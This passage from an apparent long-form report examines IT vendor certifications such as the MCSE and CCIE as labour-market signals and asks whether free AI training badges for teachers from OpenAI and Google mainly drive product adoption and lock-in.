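Employers soon notice that half the holders are unskilled and cut holders' pay to the average. People keep taking the exam because applicants without the title now look suspicious. Everyone has paid for a credential from which employers can no longer learn anything, and has less than if it had never existed.

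Making an exam harder isn't always an improvement. If the working exam cost a skilled person $12,000 instead of $5,000, it would sort people just as well, but the skilled would keep $38,000, less than they would earn if there were no exam. They would still take it, because they would earn $30,000 if they skipped it.

Real courses do teach, an effect deliberately left out of the model. A learner can benefit from a course even if employers learn little from the credential.

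### The paper MCSE

The last column of the table is close to what happened to Microsoft's MCSE title around 2000. People in the trade spoke of "paper MCSEs". The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft's *Certification Changes Raise Bar for MCSEs* (2000) defined them as people who held the title after cramming from books and practice exams, with no hands-on experience.

In *The Death of Paper MCSEs*, Ward (2005) recalls paying for a Microsoft certification course near Baltimore at the height of the boom, when advertisements promised six-figure salaries. Ward passed the last exam within about six months but could not have designed a working network. The title still led to a first job in IT, at $30,000. Later, Ward writes, it counted against applicants, because employers who knew the field had learned that people could get it without experience. This is one person's account, but it fits the sequence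 the model predicts, in which employers pay for a title until enough of them have had experience with the people who hold it.

Candidates could also get less honest help from brain dumps, websites that collected exam questions from people who had just taken the test. Adelman (2000) saw the exchanges on these sites as a sign of community, and the examples in the report are practice problems that a learner would have to think about. Other sites sold actual exam questions. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Trade Secrets from Microsoft Corporation*, Robert Keppel began selling MCSE questions and answers online in 1999. He pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets. *Brain-Dump Site Owner Sentenced to Prison Time* (Vaas, 2003) reported that he was sentenced to a year and a day in prison and had to pay Microsoft $500,000.

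Microsoft had been trying since 1998 to make its exams harder to pass without skill, through measures listed in Microsoft (1999). Candidates had to sign an agreement not to disclose questions. Anyone who failed twice had to wait 14 days before trying again, which made it slower to memorise an exam by sitting it repeatedly. Some tests became adaptive, with the computer choosing each question according to the last answer, so that no candidate saw all the questions. Some included simulated software in which candidates had to carry out a task. From June 2000 Microsoft also barred cheats for life, whereas it had previously cancelled their titles and barred them for six months.

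The larger change came in 2005, when Microsoft added simulations to the core exams for its Windows Server 2003 certifications. Candidates now had to repair a disk on screen rather than answer a question about repairing one. This required little extra learning from people who ran networks for a living but a good deal from those who studied from lists of answers, so it widened the difference in effort that the model requires. Ward expected to fail the new kind of exam.

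Cisco already had a stricter test. Candidates for its top title, Cisco Certified Internetworking Expert (CCIE), sat a written exam and then spent two days in a laboratory building a network and repairing faults in it. By July 2000 fewer than 5,000 people had passed, compared with nearly 280,000 MCSEs. Ward remembers that the CCIE almost guaranteed work. A manager interviewed in Microsoft's *Q&A* (2005) said Microsoft had not copied the laboratory exam because live exams of that kind are hard to run around the world and Microsoft was testing thousands of people every day.

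Microsoft also wanted large numbers of certified technicians because it needed people to recommend and install its new software. Directions on Microsoft pointed out that stiff exams might discourage technicians from taking an interest in Windows 2000 just when the company wanted them to promote it. The two aims conflicted over the older title, earned on Windows NT 4.0, which Microsoft had planned to withdraw from everyone who had not passed the Windows 2000 exams by the end of 2001. Briggs (1999), in *Another Shot at the Gold*, an editorial in a magazine for certified professionals, welcomed the tougher exams, which readers had been asking for, but worried that marketing seemed to be setting the timetable.

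In October 2001 Microsoft dropped its plan to retire the NT 4.0 MCSE. *Microsoft Rescinds Retirement of NT 4.0 MCSE Track* (Domingo, 2001) reported that only about 47,000 people had earned the Windows 2000 version, so the plan would have taken the title from most of its holders. Microsoft said, correctly, that customers still needed people who knew NT 4.0. From then on each title named the version of Windows it covered, and employers could decide what it was worth. One holder of the newer title told Domingo that the letters on a résumé now meant even less than they had the day before.

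### What certification did for pay

If employers valued certifications, holders should have earned more. Quan, Dattero and Galup (2007), in *Information Technology Wages and the Value of Certifications*, tested this with a 2004 salary survey by *Certification Magazine*, using the 10,630 respondents who worked in the United States. Their model, in simplified form, is:

log(pay) = a + b₁(education) + b₂(experience) + b₃(experience²) + Σλᵢ(certification i) + controls + error

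The controls include age, sex, weekly hours, company size and region. Each certification has its own coefficient λ, and its holders earn a premium of e^λ − 1 over otherwise similar people. For the CCIE among computer systems and networking staff, λ was 0.447, a premium of 56 per cent.

Quan and colleagues ran the model separately for nine kinds of job and found at least one certification with a pay premium in each. In a second analysis, by industry, the CCIE premium reached 73 per cent among general consultants. The CISSP, a vendor-neutral security certification, had a premium of between 14 and 46 per cent in seven of the nine jobs. Microsoft's MCSE with a security specialism had no premium in any of them, and among staff who ran local networks it was associated with about 18 per cent less pay. One simple interpretation is that difficult or vendor-neutral titles raised pay and a title with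 a damaged reputation didn't, which would fit the signalling model.

The figures are weak evidence that certification itself raises pay, because people choose whether to get certified. Two engineers may have the same degree, years of experience and kind of employer, but one is better at the work, already earns more and passes the CCIE, while the other doesn't try. The survey records education and experience but not ability, so the model attributes the whole difference in pay to the title. Employers who pay for certification probably also choose staff they already think well of. A more selective group passes the harder exams, so selection is likely to matter most for the titles with the largest premiums. Avoiding this bias would require comparing people who narrowly passed with people who narrowly failed, or following the same workers before and after certification.

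The sample also leans toward certification, since most respondents to the worldwide survey subscribed to a magazine about it. The rest worked at 27 invited companies, including Microsoft, Cisco and two firms that run the exams. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that people who benefit from certification may have been more likely to reply. Only 156 respondents held the CCIE, so each estimate by job and industry is based on few people.

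They were probably wrong to conclude that certification can partly substitute for education and experience. They based this on the coefficients for both, which fell slightly when they added certifications to the model. But such a fall occurs when better-educated and more experienced people are more likely to hold the certifications associated with high pay, so it doesn't show that certification can replace either one.

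Later findings are mixed. Dattero, Galup and Dhariwal (2011), in *The Determinants of Information Technology Wages*, examined degrees, certifications and management posts together and found that high pay was mainly associated with managing people, experience, education and working for a large organisation. Galup, Dattero and Quan (2016), in *The Compensation Benefit of ITIL® Skills and Certifications*, found a pay benefit from skills and certifications in ITIL, a set of practices for running IT services that isn't tied to any product. Their survey had 16,632 responses, but a larger survey doesn't remove selection bias. According to data from the research firm Foote, reported by eWeek, pay fell slightly less for certified staff than for others between 2001 and 2004, but pay for skills without a certification then recovered faster.

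Even a clean estimate of the pay premium would not show why employers pay certified workers more, a question Quan and colleagues raise at the end of their paper. The workers might have learned something while studying, or the certification might identify people who were already good. If it only identifies good people, sending the whole staff on the course won't make them better.

### Choosing between suppliers

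Novell's managers clearly hoped training would keep rivals out. Its top tier of resellers had to employ at least three CNEs, and Novell rewarded them with better margins, sales leads and advertising money. A former executive told Fisher that the aim was to keep resellers so busy that "they had no time to look at competitors". Novell's head of education compared CNEs to a loyal alumni association. This is good evidence of what the company intended, but training came with so much money that its own effect can't be separated out.

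The resellers did not always do what Novell wanted. When Novell released NetWare 4, some kept selling version 3, which they understood and which met their customers' needs. When Novell bought the WordPerfect word processor, resellers showed little interest in selling it, and some wanted to keep supplying Microsoft's programs to customers who preferred them. In the mid-1990s, Microsoft's Windows NT, which had networking built in, won enough customers that resellers could not safely ignore it, and Novell had to accommodate a rival in its own sales channel. People trained by Novell were evidently still able to consider a competitor's product, at least once their customers asked for it.

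Competitors also made it easier for trained people to switch between vendors. Microsoft excused anyone already certified by Novell, Banyan or Sun from its networking exam, and Novell offered MCSEs a similar exemption. In surveys, 50 to 60 per cent of people arriving for an exam already held a certification, sometimes from another company. Adelman compared the titles to piano concertos because learning one well makes the next one easier. Switching still had costs, but much of what a CNE knew about networks also applied to other companies' products.

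A certified workforce did not protect Novell for long either. By late 1999 about 175,000 people held the CNE and 370,000 held the junior title for network administrators. In 2001 eWeek's *Novell Certification* described a company struggling to reinvent itself after losing its place in the Nasdaq-100 share index. The certified workers may have slowed the decline, since they had reasons to keep NetWare running, but we can't know how Novell would have done without them.

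There is almost no evidence about how certification affected professionals' own judgment. None of these studies compared the products that certified specialists recommended with the choices of similar people without certification. The wage studies measured pay, while Adelman counted titles and job postings and complained of knowing almost nothing about who the holders were. Even a survey showing that firms with many CNEs bought a lot of NetWare would be hard to interpret, because buying NetWare was a reason to hire a CNE. A Florida school district told Novell it had hired one for that reason, after the contractors installing its network said the CNE was the industry standard.

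Briggs's editorial gives a small example of how a certification could bias advice. Readers at small firms with no plans to install Windows 2000 complained that they couldn't get the practice they needed to keep their MCSE. If their boss asked whether to upgrade, they had a personal reason to say yes. Directions on Microsoft's *Microsoft Certification Broadened, Extended* (2001) treats the end of forced retirement for certifications mainly as a way to avoid a sharp drop in the number of MCSEs, but ending it also removed this conflict of interest.

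### The same test for short AI badges

A short badge from OpenAI or Google takes a teacher little time to earn. If an hour of a teacher's time is worth $40, one who already uses AI well might finish in half an hour, at a cost of $20. A beginner might need an hour and a half, including a second try at the quiz, at a cost of $60. If the badge is worth more than $60 to each of them, both will earn it, and a principal can't tell from it which of them uses AI well. If nearly everyone who starts can pass, the skilled and the unskilled have nearly the same costs, and the condition in Spence's model fails.

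AI also gives candidates a cheaper way to cheat than Keppel's brain dump. If no one supervises the quiz, a learner can paste the questions into a chatbot, possibly the one the course is about.

A badge from a short course may still be a sign of enthusiasm. An evening AI course is less of a burden for a teacher who likes the technology than for one who distrusts it, so those who finish voluntarily are probably keener than their colleagues. That could help a principal who is looking for someone to run a pilot. It is less helpful to one who wants advice on whether to buy AI at all, because the badge would lead the principal to the colleagues most likely to say yes. Once a district makes the badge compulsory, it is no longer a sign of enthusiasm.

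Microsoft's experience suggests that an informative AI credential would need a supervised test in which candidates do the work, for instance finding the errors in a chatbot's lesson plan. Such tests are expensive, and fewer people pass them. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, was the only vendor Adelman found that published its pass rate, and 60 per cent of candidates passed its six-hour practical exam. OpenAI aims to certify millions of people, so it has much the same reason as Microsoft had to prefer something easier to run.

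## How free training leads to adoption and raises the cost of switching

A badge that almost anyone can earn gives an employer little information, but the company that issues it can still benefit over time. For example, a teacher takes the free course and starts to use the product, builds lessons and habits around it over some months, and is then on the staff when the school decides what to pay for. Any of these steps can fail. Some people finish a course and never open the tool again, and a teacher who likes one chatbot may work in a district that buys another. Researchers have measured the first step fairly well for AI in general, though not for company badges, and have hardly measured the last.

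### Why the course costs nothing

Novell sold its courses at a profit, while OpenAI and Google give theirs away. A course in ChatGPT and ChatGPT itself are what economists call complements, products where having more of one makes people want more of the other, as with printers and ink. A firm that sells only courses has to make money on them, but a firm that also sells the software can lose money on the course and make it back on subscriptions.

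A company can earn more by giving a course away than by charging for it if enough learners later lead to paid accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that a course costs the company $1 per learner to run, and that it attracts 1,000 teachers at a price of $20 and 10,000 when it is free. One learner in 20 later leads to a paid account, which earns the company $150 over its life. Charging earns $19,000 from the course after costs and $7,500 from accounts, or $26,500 in all. Giving the course away loses $10,000 but earns $75,000 from accounts, leaving $65,000. If only one learner in 100 led to a paid account, charging would earn more, at $20,500 compared with $5,000. The two options earn the same at about one learner in 47. A company that keeps giving a course away therefore probably expects it to produce customers at a high enough rate, unless it has other reasons, such as goodwill or public spirit.

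Novell could charge for training because a network did not work until a trained person installed it. Anyone can type a question into a chatbot without training, so an AI company has to persuade people that a course is worth even an hour of their time.

Some sellers can afford to give away more than the course. *Teachers as Market Influencers* (Saldaña, Welner and colleagues, 2021) discusses cross-subsidy, in which one arm of a firm cuts a price, perhaps to nothing, and another arm makes up the loss. The campaign group Tech Transparency Project applied the same reasoning to Google's school business in an undated report. It argued that Apple has to earn money on laptops and Microsoft on software, but Google can supply schools at cost or below because it earns its money from advertising. The group also claimed that Google gets data about millions of new users in return. This claim is weaker,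 since the group itself says Google has not properly answered whether it uses school activity to build profiles of pupils.

### Which skills a seller would rather pay for

The economist Gary Becker, in *Investment in Human Capital* (1962), asked why a firm would train workers who might then leave. He distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from specific training, which does so only or mainly at the firm that provides it. A firm in a competitive labour market can't recover what it spends on general training, because it must then raise the worker's wage to what a rival would offer or lose the worker. Workers therefore pay for general training themselves, usually by accepting low pay while they learn. A firm will help pay for specific training, because no rival offers extra for it.

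An AI company that trains teachers may lose them as customers to other suppliers, much as an employer may lose the workers it trains. Suppose a good course leads a school to spend an extra $60 a year per teacher on AI. If the course taught only transferable skills, the school might buy from any supplier, and a company with 30 per cent of the market could expect about $18 of that money. If the course taught the company's own product, and four in five schools stayed with it, the company could expect $48, so it would be willing to pay more than twice as much for this course. A company with 90 per cent of the market could expect $54 from teaching transferable skills, so it would have much less reason to care which kind of course it taught.

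By this reasoning, private funding is weakest for training in how to check AI output and decide when not to use AI. Checking skills are just as useful to a rival's customers, and deciding not to use AI can reduce a company's sales. Schools also have a reason to underpay for this training, because teachers take transferable skills to their next job. That leaves teachers themselves and public bodies to pay for it.

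The prediction fits the OpenAI Academy's product courses better than Anthropic's AI Fluency course. Becker's theory has the same trouble with employers, many of whom do pay for general training. In the 1990s, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke attributed this to frictions that stop trained workers from being paid their full value elsewhere, for example because other employers can't tell how good they are. An AI company may likewise benefit from teaching transferable skills if something else, such as saved work and school accounts, keeps its customers. It may also want a reputation for being responsible.

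### Whether training leads people to use AI

The best evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to government records. For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 18,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect. Workers thought ChatGPT could make them much more productive, but many said their employer restricted it or they needed training before using it.

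Humlum and Vestergaard also ran an experiment, described by the University of Chicago's business school, in which they told some workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save on their tasks. Those workers came to expect larger savings, but when surveyed later they were no more likely to have started using the tool. Even among people who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, 50 to 60 per cent did not intend to use it for that task. At least in Denmark, then, telling people that AI saves time is not enough to increase adoption. A course also gives them practice, and an employer's course gives them permission to use the tool, which may matter more.

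Later Danish figures, from 11 occupations that include teaching, show a similar pattern. Among typical workers, chatbot adoption was 47 per cent without their employer's encouragement and 83 per cent with it. But encouragement included, among other things, training (which 30 per cent of employees had received) and chatbots that the employer had set up itself. Employers who encourage AI may also have staff who are already keener to use it. The gap is large enough that encouragement surely explains some of it, but the figures don't isolate the effect of a course.

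American teachers have taken up AI quickly. In autumn 2023, nearly one in five used it for teaching, according to *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals* by Kaufman, Woo and colleagues. In 2026, 59 per cent used it for school work and teaching, according to a survey by the Walton Family Foundation and Gallup. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of the rise. OpenAI's course for teachers dates from December 2025 and Google's series from 2026, so most of the growth probably came before either could have had much effect.

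District leaders interviewed by the research organisation RAND (2024) had put more effort into raising teachers' use of AI than into rules for pupils, mainly because they thought AI could make teachers' jobs easier. An AI company that offers such a district a free course is helping it do what it already intended.

Free training is most valuable to districts that can't train teachers themselves. According to Education Week (2025), RAND found that 67 per cent of low-poverty districts had provided AI training, against 39 per cent of high-poverty ones. Based on districts' plans, RAND expected those shares to reach nearly all low-poverty districts and six in ten high-poverty ones by autumn 2025. In a poor district a company's course may be a teacher's only training, so its benefits and influence are likely to be greatest there. Many teachers also have no formal school guidance to weigh against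 a course's advice. Gallup found in early 2026 that 34 per cent of public schoolteachers got no guidance from administrators on using AI for a range of tasks, and another 48 per cent got only informal guidance.

Some teachers will not come to a voluntary course. When Education Week (2026) asked 651 teachers how eager they were to learn about using AI in their teaching, 13 per cent answered "not at all" and 24 per cent "slightly". A company that compared badge holders with other teachers would therefore find the badge holders using more AI even if its course had changed nothing. To measure the course's effect, a district could offer places by lottery and compare the teachers who won with those who lost.

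### Whether the extra use helps pupils

The company gains from extra use whether or not pupils do. One of the first randomised trials in real classrooms gives some reason for concern. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes the trial, led by Alp Sungu of the University of Pennsylvania. In spring 2025 Sungu's team randomly assigned 193 teachers at a chain of private schools in Turkey to receive an AI assistant or carry on as usual. The assistant ran on ChatGPT and followed the national curriculum. Over ten weeks the teachers mostly used it to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

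Pupils whose teachers had the assistant found their classes less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. These declines were modest, and larger where the teacher had already been a heavy user of AI. Average achievement did not change, but where a teacher's pupils had lower marks before the trial, achievement and confidence both fell. The marks came from externally run exams, so harsher grading by teachers with the assistant cannot explain the drop in achievement.

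Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat the output as a first draft and weaker ones hand it out unchanged. The team did not watch lessons or read the materials, so this is a guess. The comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial measured the effect of one assistant against whatever teachers did on their own. Sungu thinks the results may therefore understate the risk.

The trial gave teachers a tool and did not test a course, so it can't show that training does harm. But a free course that gets everyone to use AI more, without changing how they use it, would probably repeat what happened in Turkey. A course that taught the weaker teachers to revise the tool's output might do better, and Sungu argues for that kind of training. A seller would naturally track the number of new users, which doesn't show whether a course has changed how people use AI.

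### Teachers as ambassadors

Teachers can turn a colleague's habit into a school's routine more easily than a company can, and companies have recruited teachers to do this for years. Saldaña and colleagues read the websites of programmes in which Google, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon make teachers brand ambassadors, who promote a product to other teachers in return for money or other benefits. Most people trust teachers, and teachers talk to the colleagues, parents and administrators the companies want to reach.

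The programmes require much more than earning a badge does. At the time of Saldaña and colleagues' study, a teacher who wanted to become a Google Certified Trainer had to take a course, pass Google's tests and submit a three-minute video. The two required certificates cost $10 and $25, and the trainer's assessment cost another $15. To keep the title, a trainer had to run and report at least 12 training events a year. A Google Certified Coach had to report at least 100 hours a year of one-to-one coaching of other educators. Amazon expected its Cloud Ambassadors to "evangelize" its education service at least twice a year, through a post, an event or a workshop.

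Few of the rewards were cash. Amazon offered training, early access to services, and gear, and Google promoted its trainer title as something to put on a CV and a way to earn extra income. Apple had 2,947 Distinguished Educators, whose travel might be paid for if Apple asked them to speak at an event. These rewards suit ambitious teachers whose schools have little to offer them.

The companies recognised the conflict of interest to varying degrees. Apple's agreement told teachers to get approval from their school's lawyer or ethics official before accepting certain benefits. Amazon generally avoided recruiting superintendents and other leaders because they make purchasing decisions, but it could still recruit the people those leaders ask for advice.

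Saldaña and colleagues argue that once a teacher becomes an ambassador, it is almost impossible for parents, supervisors or the teacher to tell whether the company's incentives affected a classroom decision. They did not measure whether schools with ambassadors bought more, or whether ambassadors chose worse products. What companies ask for and offer is good evidence of their purpose, but it doesn't show what effect the programs have.

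OpenAI's new trainer scheme and Google's guides for local sessions both rely on teachers to train their colleagues. These teachers may well feel that they are simply helping colleagues, and often they are. But an ambassador who has run 12 Gemini workshops has an audience, a title and prepared material that all lose value if the district changes supplier.

### From routine to purchase

Google's rise in American schools is the clearest example of teachers getting used to a product before schools decided whether to buy it. The Tech Transparency Project traced part of this rise through public records. Google piloted a teacher academy in November 2006 and expected each teacher it certified to lead at least three sessions for local educators. Esther Wojcicki, a teacher and Google consultant who helped design the programme, told teachers to have pupils open Gmail accounts and, if their district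 blocked email, to sign up for dummy accounts. According to the group, Google also shifted much of the cost of training to schools' professional development budgets, and a small industry grew up to provide the training.

The group chose its evidence to make a case against Google and left out obvious reasons for Google's success. Chromebooks were cheap and easy to manage, and many schools had no better option. Still, the records show that teachers and pupils were using the product before the district had considered it, which is the order a company would want.

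Google's Chromebooks are in about 80 per cent of American classrooms, according to a lawsuit that parents from eight states filed on 1 December 2026 over AI in Google's school products. Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a statement from the parents' lawyers, alleges that Google went into education to make children lifelong customers. No court has ruled on that allegation. In ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026), Google said that it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms and would review the claims.

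Districts could avoid choosing a product out of habit by comparing suppliers before they buy, and state guidance might help them do it. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1,539 pages of AI guidance that 35 states and Puerto Rico had issued for schools. Of the documents, 92 per cent mention training for teachers and other staff, usually without specifying who should provide it or what it should achieve. Most (83 per cent) mention evaluating vendors, but many give no practical advice on how to do it, though Montana, Michigan and North Carolina provide scoring sheets that districts can use. Only a third of the documents address the IT staff who would probably do much of the evaluating.

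North Carolina also tells schools to train all staff and pupils in AI literacy before spending on tools. This is sensible advice, because people who understand AI are better at choosing AI tools. But if a district uses a company's free course for the training, staff will learn on that company's product before the district compares it with others.

States rely heavily on a few nonprofits for this guidance. Of the 36 documents, 28 cite TeachAI, which the computing education nonprofit Code.org helped launch, and Wyoming's uses some of TeachAI's template word for word. Twenty cite ISTE, whose parent body is Google's partner in the badge series, and 16 cite Digital Promise, which Google's charity supports. These citations are not evidence that Google's money shaped the guidance. ISTE was setting standards for technology in schools long before anyone offered AI badges. But a state that wants a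 source with no ties to an AI company has to check for them.

### When a school gains by switching

Suppose a school has trained its teachers on one AI tool and a rival offers an equally good one for less. Three quantities determine the cost of relearning. The first is *h*, the hours a teacher took to learn the present tool. The second is *w*, what an hour of a teacher's time costs. The third is *g*, the transferable share of the training, from 0 (nothing carries over) to 1 (everything does). Relearning then costs (1 − *g*) × *h* × *w* per teacher, and the school gains by moving only if

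yearly saving per teacher × years of use > (1 − *g*) × *h* × *w*

Suppose a hypothetical school values its teachers' time at $40 an hour, and each teacher has spent ten hours learning its current AI tool. A rival tool would cost $60 less per teacher each year. If 40 per cent of the training carries over, each teacher needs six hours to relearn, which costs $240 and takes four years to recover. If 80 per cent carries over, relearning costs $80 and takes 1.3 years to recover. A school that expects to replace its tools every three years would save money by switching in the second case but not in the first.

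A school that switches AI products leaves behind its teachers' saved prompts, lesson plans and custom chatbots as well as their skills. It also leaves behind the district's accounts, privacy agreements and links to other software. The last column below adds three hours per teacher for the move, valued at $120.

| Share of training that transfers | Cost of relearning | Years to recover it | Years to recover it with moving work |
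|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $240 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | $160 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 0.8 | $80 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

The current supplier can make the same calculation. If a school plans three years ahead and 40 per cent of its training transfers, the supplier can charge up to $80 a year more per teacher than an equally good rival before the savings from switching exceed the cost of relearning. If 80 per cent transfers, the limit is about $27. This margin is the value of lock-in to the seller, and it grows with each hour a teacher spends on product-specific training.

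A badge from a short course adds very little to the cost of switching. OpenAI's course for teachers takes 45 minutes, so even if only 40 per cent carried over to a rival product, relearning the rest would cost $18, which a saving of $60 a year would cover in under four months. If there is lock-in, it comes from the months of use after the course. Until OpenAI's free offer to American schoolteachers ends in June 2028, no rival can undercut it on price. After that, teachers who have used ChatGPT every week will have spent far more than 45 minutes on it, and the comparison with rivals will depend on a price that schools don't yet know.

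The condition ignores differences in quality, and a rival that is better as well as cheaper would win sooner. It also treats the school as one decision-maker, although the district saves the subscription money while teachers do the relearning, often in the evenings. A district that looks only at its budget will switch too readily, and a committee of teachers may resist a change that would be worthwhile overall. The condition also leaves out that a rival can make switching easier with free months or tools that import saved work, much as Microsoft excused people with Novell certificates from one of its exams.

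The Los Angeles school district recently had to consider the cost of switching suppliers. In early November 2026 Google said that it would turn off its Gemini chatbot and search tools by default for schools, and that schools that banned AI would lose Google Search too. Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026) reported in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* that the district, which has half a million pupils, then disabled the AI summaries in Google's search results on school devices, probably with another company's software. The district's chief information officer, Jack Kelanic, told a school board committee that it could change its default search engine "literally overnight".

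Kelanic was probably right about search, which takes almost no training and holds little of a school's work, but Chromebooks, Docs and Classroom would take far longer to replace. Kelanic also had a reason to sound ready to leave, since the district was pressing Google to change its terms. The pressure in this dispute comes from Google's decision to tie two products together and has little to do with training. The district had already blocked Google's AI chat mode for pupils but not for staff, so banning pupils' use need not interrupt teachers' habits.

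### Evidence from computers, networks and hospitals

Nobody has tested the switching condition on AI tools, but economists have studied lock-in with older technology. In *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement?* (1993), Shane Greenstein examined which suppliers US government agencies chose when they bought mainframes, the large central computers. Agencies were more likely to buy from a supplier they already used, even after Greenstein allowed for other reasons why the two might suit each other. He also found some evidence that agencies avoided machines incompatible with the ones they had. Federal agencies had to follow rules meant to encourage competition, so private buyers may have been more loyal. But agencies that changed supplier often had to rewrite their programs, which is a much larger job than learning a new chatbot.

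Pei-yu Chen and Chris Forman's *Can Vendors Influence Switching Costs and Compatibility in an Environment with Open Standards?* (2006) examined business purchases of routers and switches, which direct network traffic. Open standards let equipment from different companies exchange data, so buyers could in principle mix brands freely, but Chen and Forman found that switching costs stayed high. Cisco, the leading supplier, had certified large numbers of engineers. However, the effect of the engineers' knowledge can't be separated in purchase records from other reasons to stay with one brand, such as simpler maintenance.

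A lawsuit between Cisco and Arista Networks shows how skills affect the cost of switching suppliers. Engineers control network equipment largely by typing commands, and many had learned Cisco's. Arista, a younger rival, built network switches that accepted many of the same commands. Its chief executive, a former Cisco executive, had said that an expert with Cisco's top certification, the CCIE, could use Arista's equipment right away. In the switching condition, Arista had brought *g* close to 1. Cisco sued in 2014, accusing Arista of copying more than 500 commands.

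In December 2016 a jury found that Arista had infringed Cisco's copyright in its user interfaces but owed nothing for it. The jury accepted a defence for copying material whose form is largely dictated by outside circumstances, such as industry expectations. The wider dispute, which also involved patents, continued until 2018, when Arista paid Cisco $400 million to settle. A rival can spare people most of the relearning by copying what they already know, but it may have to defend the copying in court. Cisco fought for years to stop Arista's copying, which suggests that it highly valued engineers' familiarity with its interfaces.

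Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records software to many large American hospitals, controls training more tightly than the AI companies do. Candidates for an Epic certification generally need an employer to sponsor them, usually a hospital that uses Epic or a consulting firm that installs it, and Epic teaches and examines its own courses. The difference makes commercial sense because OpenAI and Google want as many people as possible to start using their tools, while Epic's customers have already signed large contracts and need the installation to go well. Limiting certification to people who are about to work on a real system helps the installation succeed, which also matters because a botched records system can harm patients.

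It also lets Epic influence who can become qualified to work on its product. A hospital's managers would naturally consult its certified staff about changing supplier, and those staff's certifications would be of little use there after a change. How often this affects their advice is unknown. Hospitals have stronger reasons to stay, above all the cost and danger of moving millions of patient records, so the small number of large hospitals that leave is little evidence of certification's effect.

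### Whether chatbot skills carry over

There is a good argument that training adds little to the cost of switching between AI products. Most chatbots look alike and take ordinary language, so a teacher who has learned to write a good prompt for one can do the same with any of its rivals. Companies also replace their models every few months, so even a teacher who stays with one supplier has to relearn some of how its chatbot works. The switching condition should subtract the cost of this relearning from the cost of leaving. If *g* is 0.9 or higher, ten hours of training would add at most $40 per teacher to the cost of a move, and schools could ignore it.

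This argument is probably right about prompting but less convincing about the other things that tie people to a platform. The educators in Xiao and colleagues' study built all their chatbots on one platform, and moving to another would mean rebuilding the ones they still used, however well their skills transferred. Google has put Gemini inside Classroom, where teachers already set and collect work. An AI tool becomes harder to replace with a plain chat window as it does more inside a school's other software. Lock-in may therefore depend more on saved work and connected systems than on what people learn in a course, and the course matters mainly because it gets people to start building on one platform.

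An experiment could measure *g* directly. Researchers would assign teachers at random to practise on tool A, on tool B or not at all, then give them all the same tasks on tool B, such as planning a unit or finding mistakes in a generated quiz. Graders who did not know each teacher's group would mark the results. If untrained teachers needed ten hours to reach a set standard on B and teachers trained on A needed two, *g* would be 0.8. The researchers should repeat the test after several months of use, because a measurement taken after a 45-minute course would be weak evidence about habits.

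To test what people recommend, each teacher could also advise a fictional principal after the training, choosing between the two tools at randomly varied prices. If teachers trained on A kept recommending it when B was equally good and $60 cheaper, and *g* was high, relearning could not explain their choice. Familiarity or goodwill would be more likely reasons, and a rival could not remove those by copying A's interface.

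## What the courses teach and what their tests measure

How much of a teacher's skill would carry over to a rival's chatbot depends partly on how much time the training spent on each topic. Nobody appears to have published a content analysis of company AI courses, in which researchers sort each lesson by topic and check one another's sorting, so any comparison has to rely on a few syllabuses.

The nearest equivalent study, *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris, 2026), maps six university courses related to AI. All six dealt with harms such as bias and loss of privacy, though some did not connect them to the technical choices behind them. Skills like critical evaluation came up in projects and discussions, but the courses seldom tested them explicitly. This is early work, and half the courses came from the researchers'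 own university, but it is still a reason not to treat a university syllabus as the ideal.

### Four courses side by side

Three of the courses below come from companies: OpenAI's ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers, a session for schoolteachers from Google's AI Educator Series, and Anthropic's *AI Fluency for pK–12 Educators*, made with the nonprofit Teach For America. The comparison is AI for Learning, the course in which 87 educators built their chatbots. According to Xiao and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University's Open Learning Initiative developed the course, which takes nine weeks at about four hours a week. MIT's Day of AI is another public programme, but Zhang and colleagues describe it as mainly helping teachers bring AI literacy into the subjects they already teach, so it is a poor match for courses on a teacher's own use of AI.

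| | ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers | Google session | AI Fluency for pK–12 Educators | AI for Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a product | 25 of 63 items on ChatGPT's interface and tools, 19 more on prompts and uses | 9 of 15 minutes | No separate lesson | Prompt writing and a chatbot project |
| Checking output | Inside other modules | Part of the demonstration, and the subject of one school session in 14 | One of four parts of the framework, plus a lesson on AI's limits | One of three objectives |
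| Privacy and bias | Privacy is in a nine-item module, and bias is not listed | A reminder about pupils' data | A lesson on ethics and responsible use | Part of one objective |
| Comparing products | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Deciding against AI | Not listed | Not listed | Part of deciding what to delegate | Not listed |

OpenAI's course has 63 items: 7 videos, 48 readings and 8 assignments. The largest module, with 14 items, introduces ChatGPT's image generator, Canvas editor, Voice Mode and web search. Responsible use gets 9 items, a seventh of the total, although OpenAI calls it a central theme. Items differ in length and a theme can run through several modules, so these shares are only a rough guide to the time spent on each topic. Even so, someone who finishes the course will have spent much more time on what ChatGPT can do than on when it goes wrong.

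The course does teach teachers to check ChatGPT's answers. A course developer who took OpenAI's course in December 2025 noted five strategies for improving an answer, and the first was to use professional judgment to find its gaps. The course gave more specific advice on web searches, telling teachers to ask for limitations or conflicting evidence and to open the linked sources before making an important decision. Another strategy, asking ChatGPT to explain its reasoning, is weaker because a chatbot can give a convincing explanation of a wrong answer.

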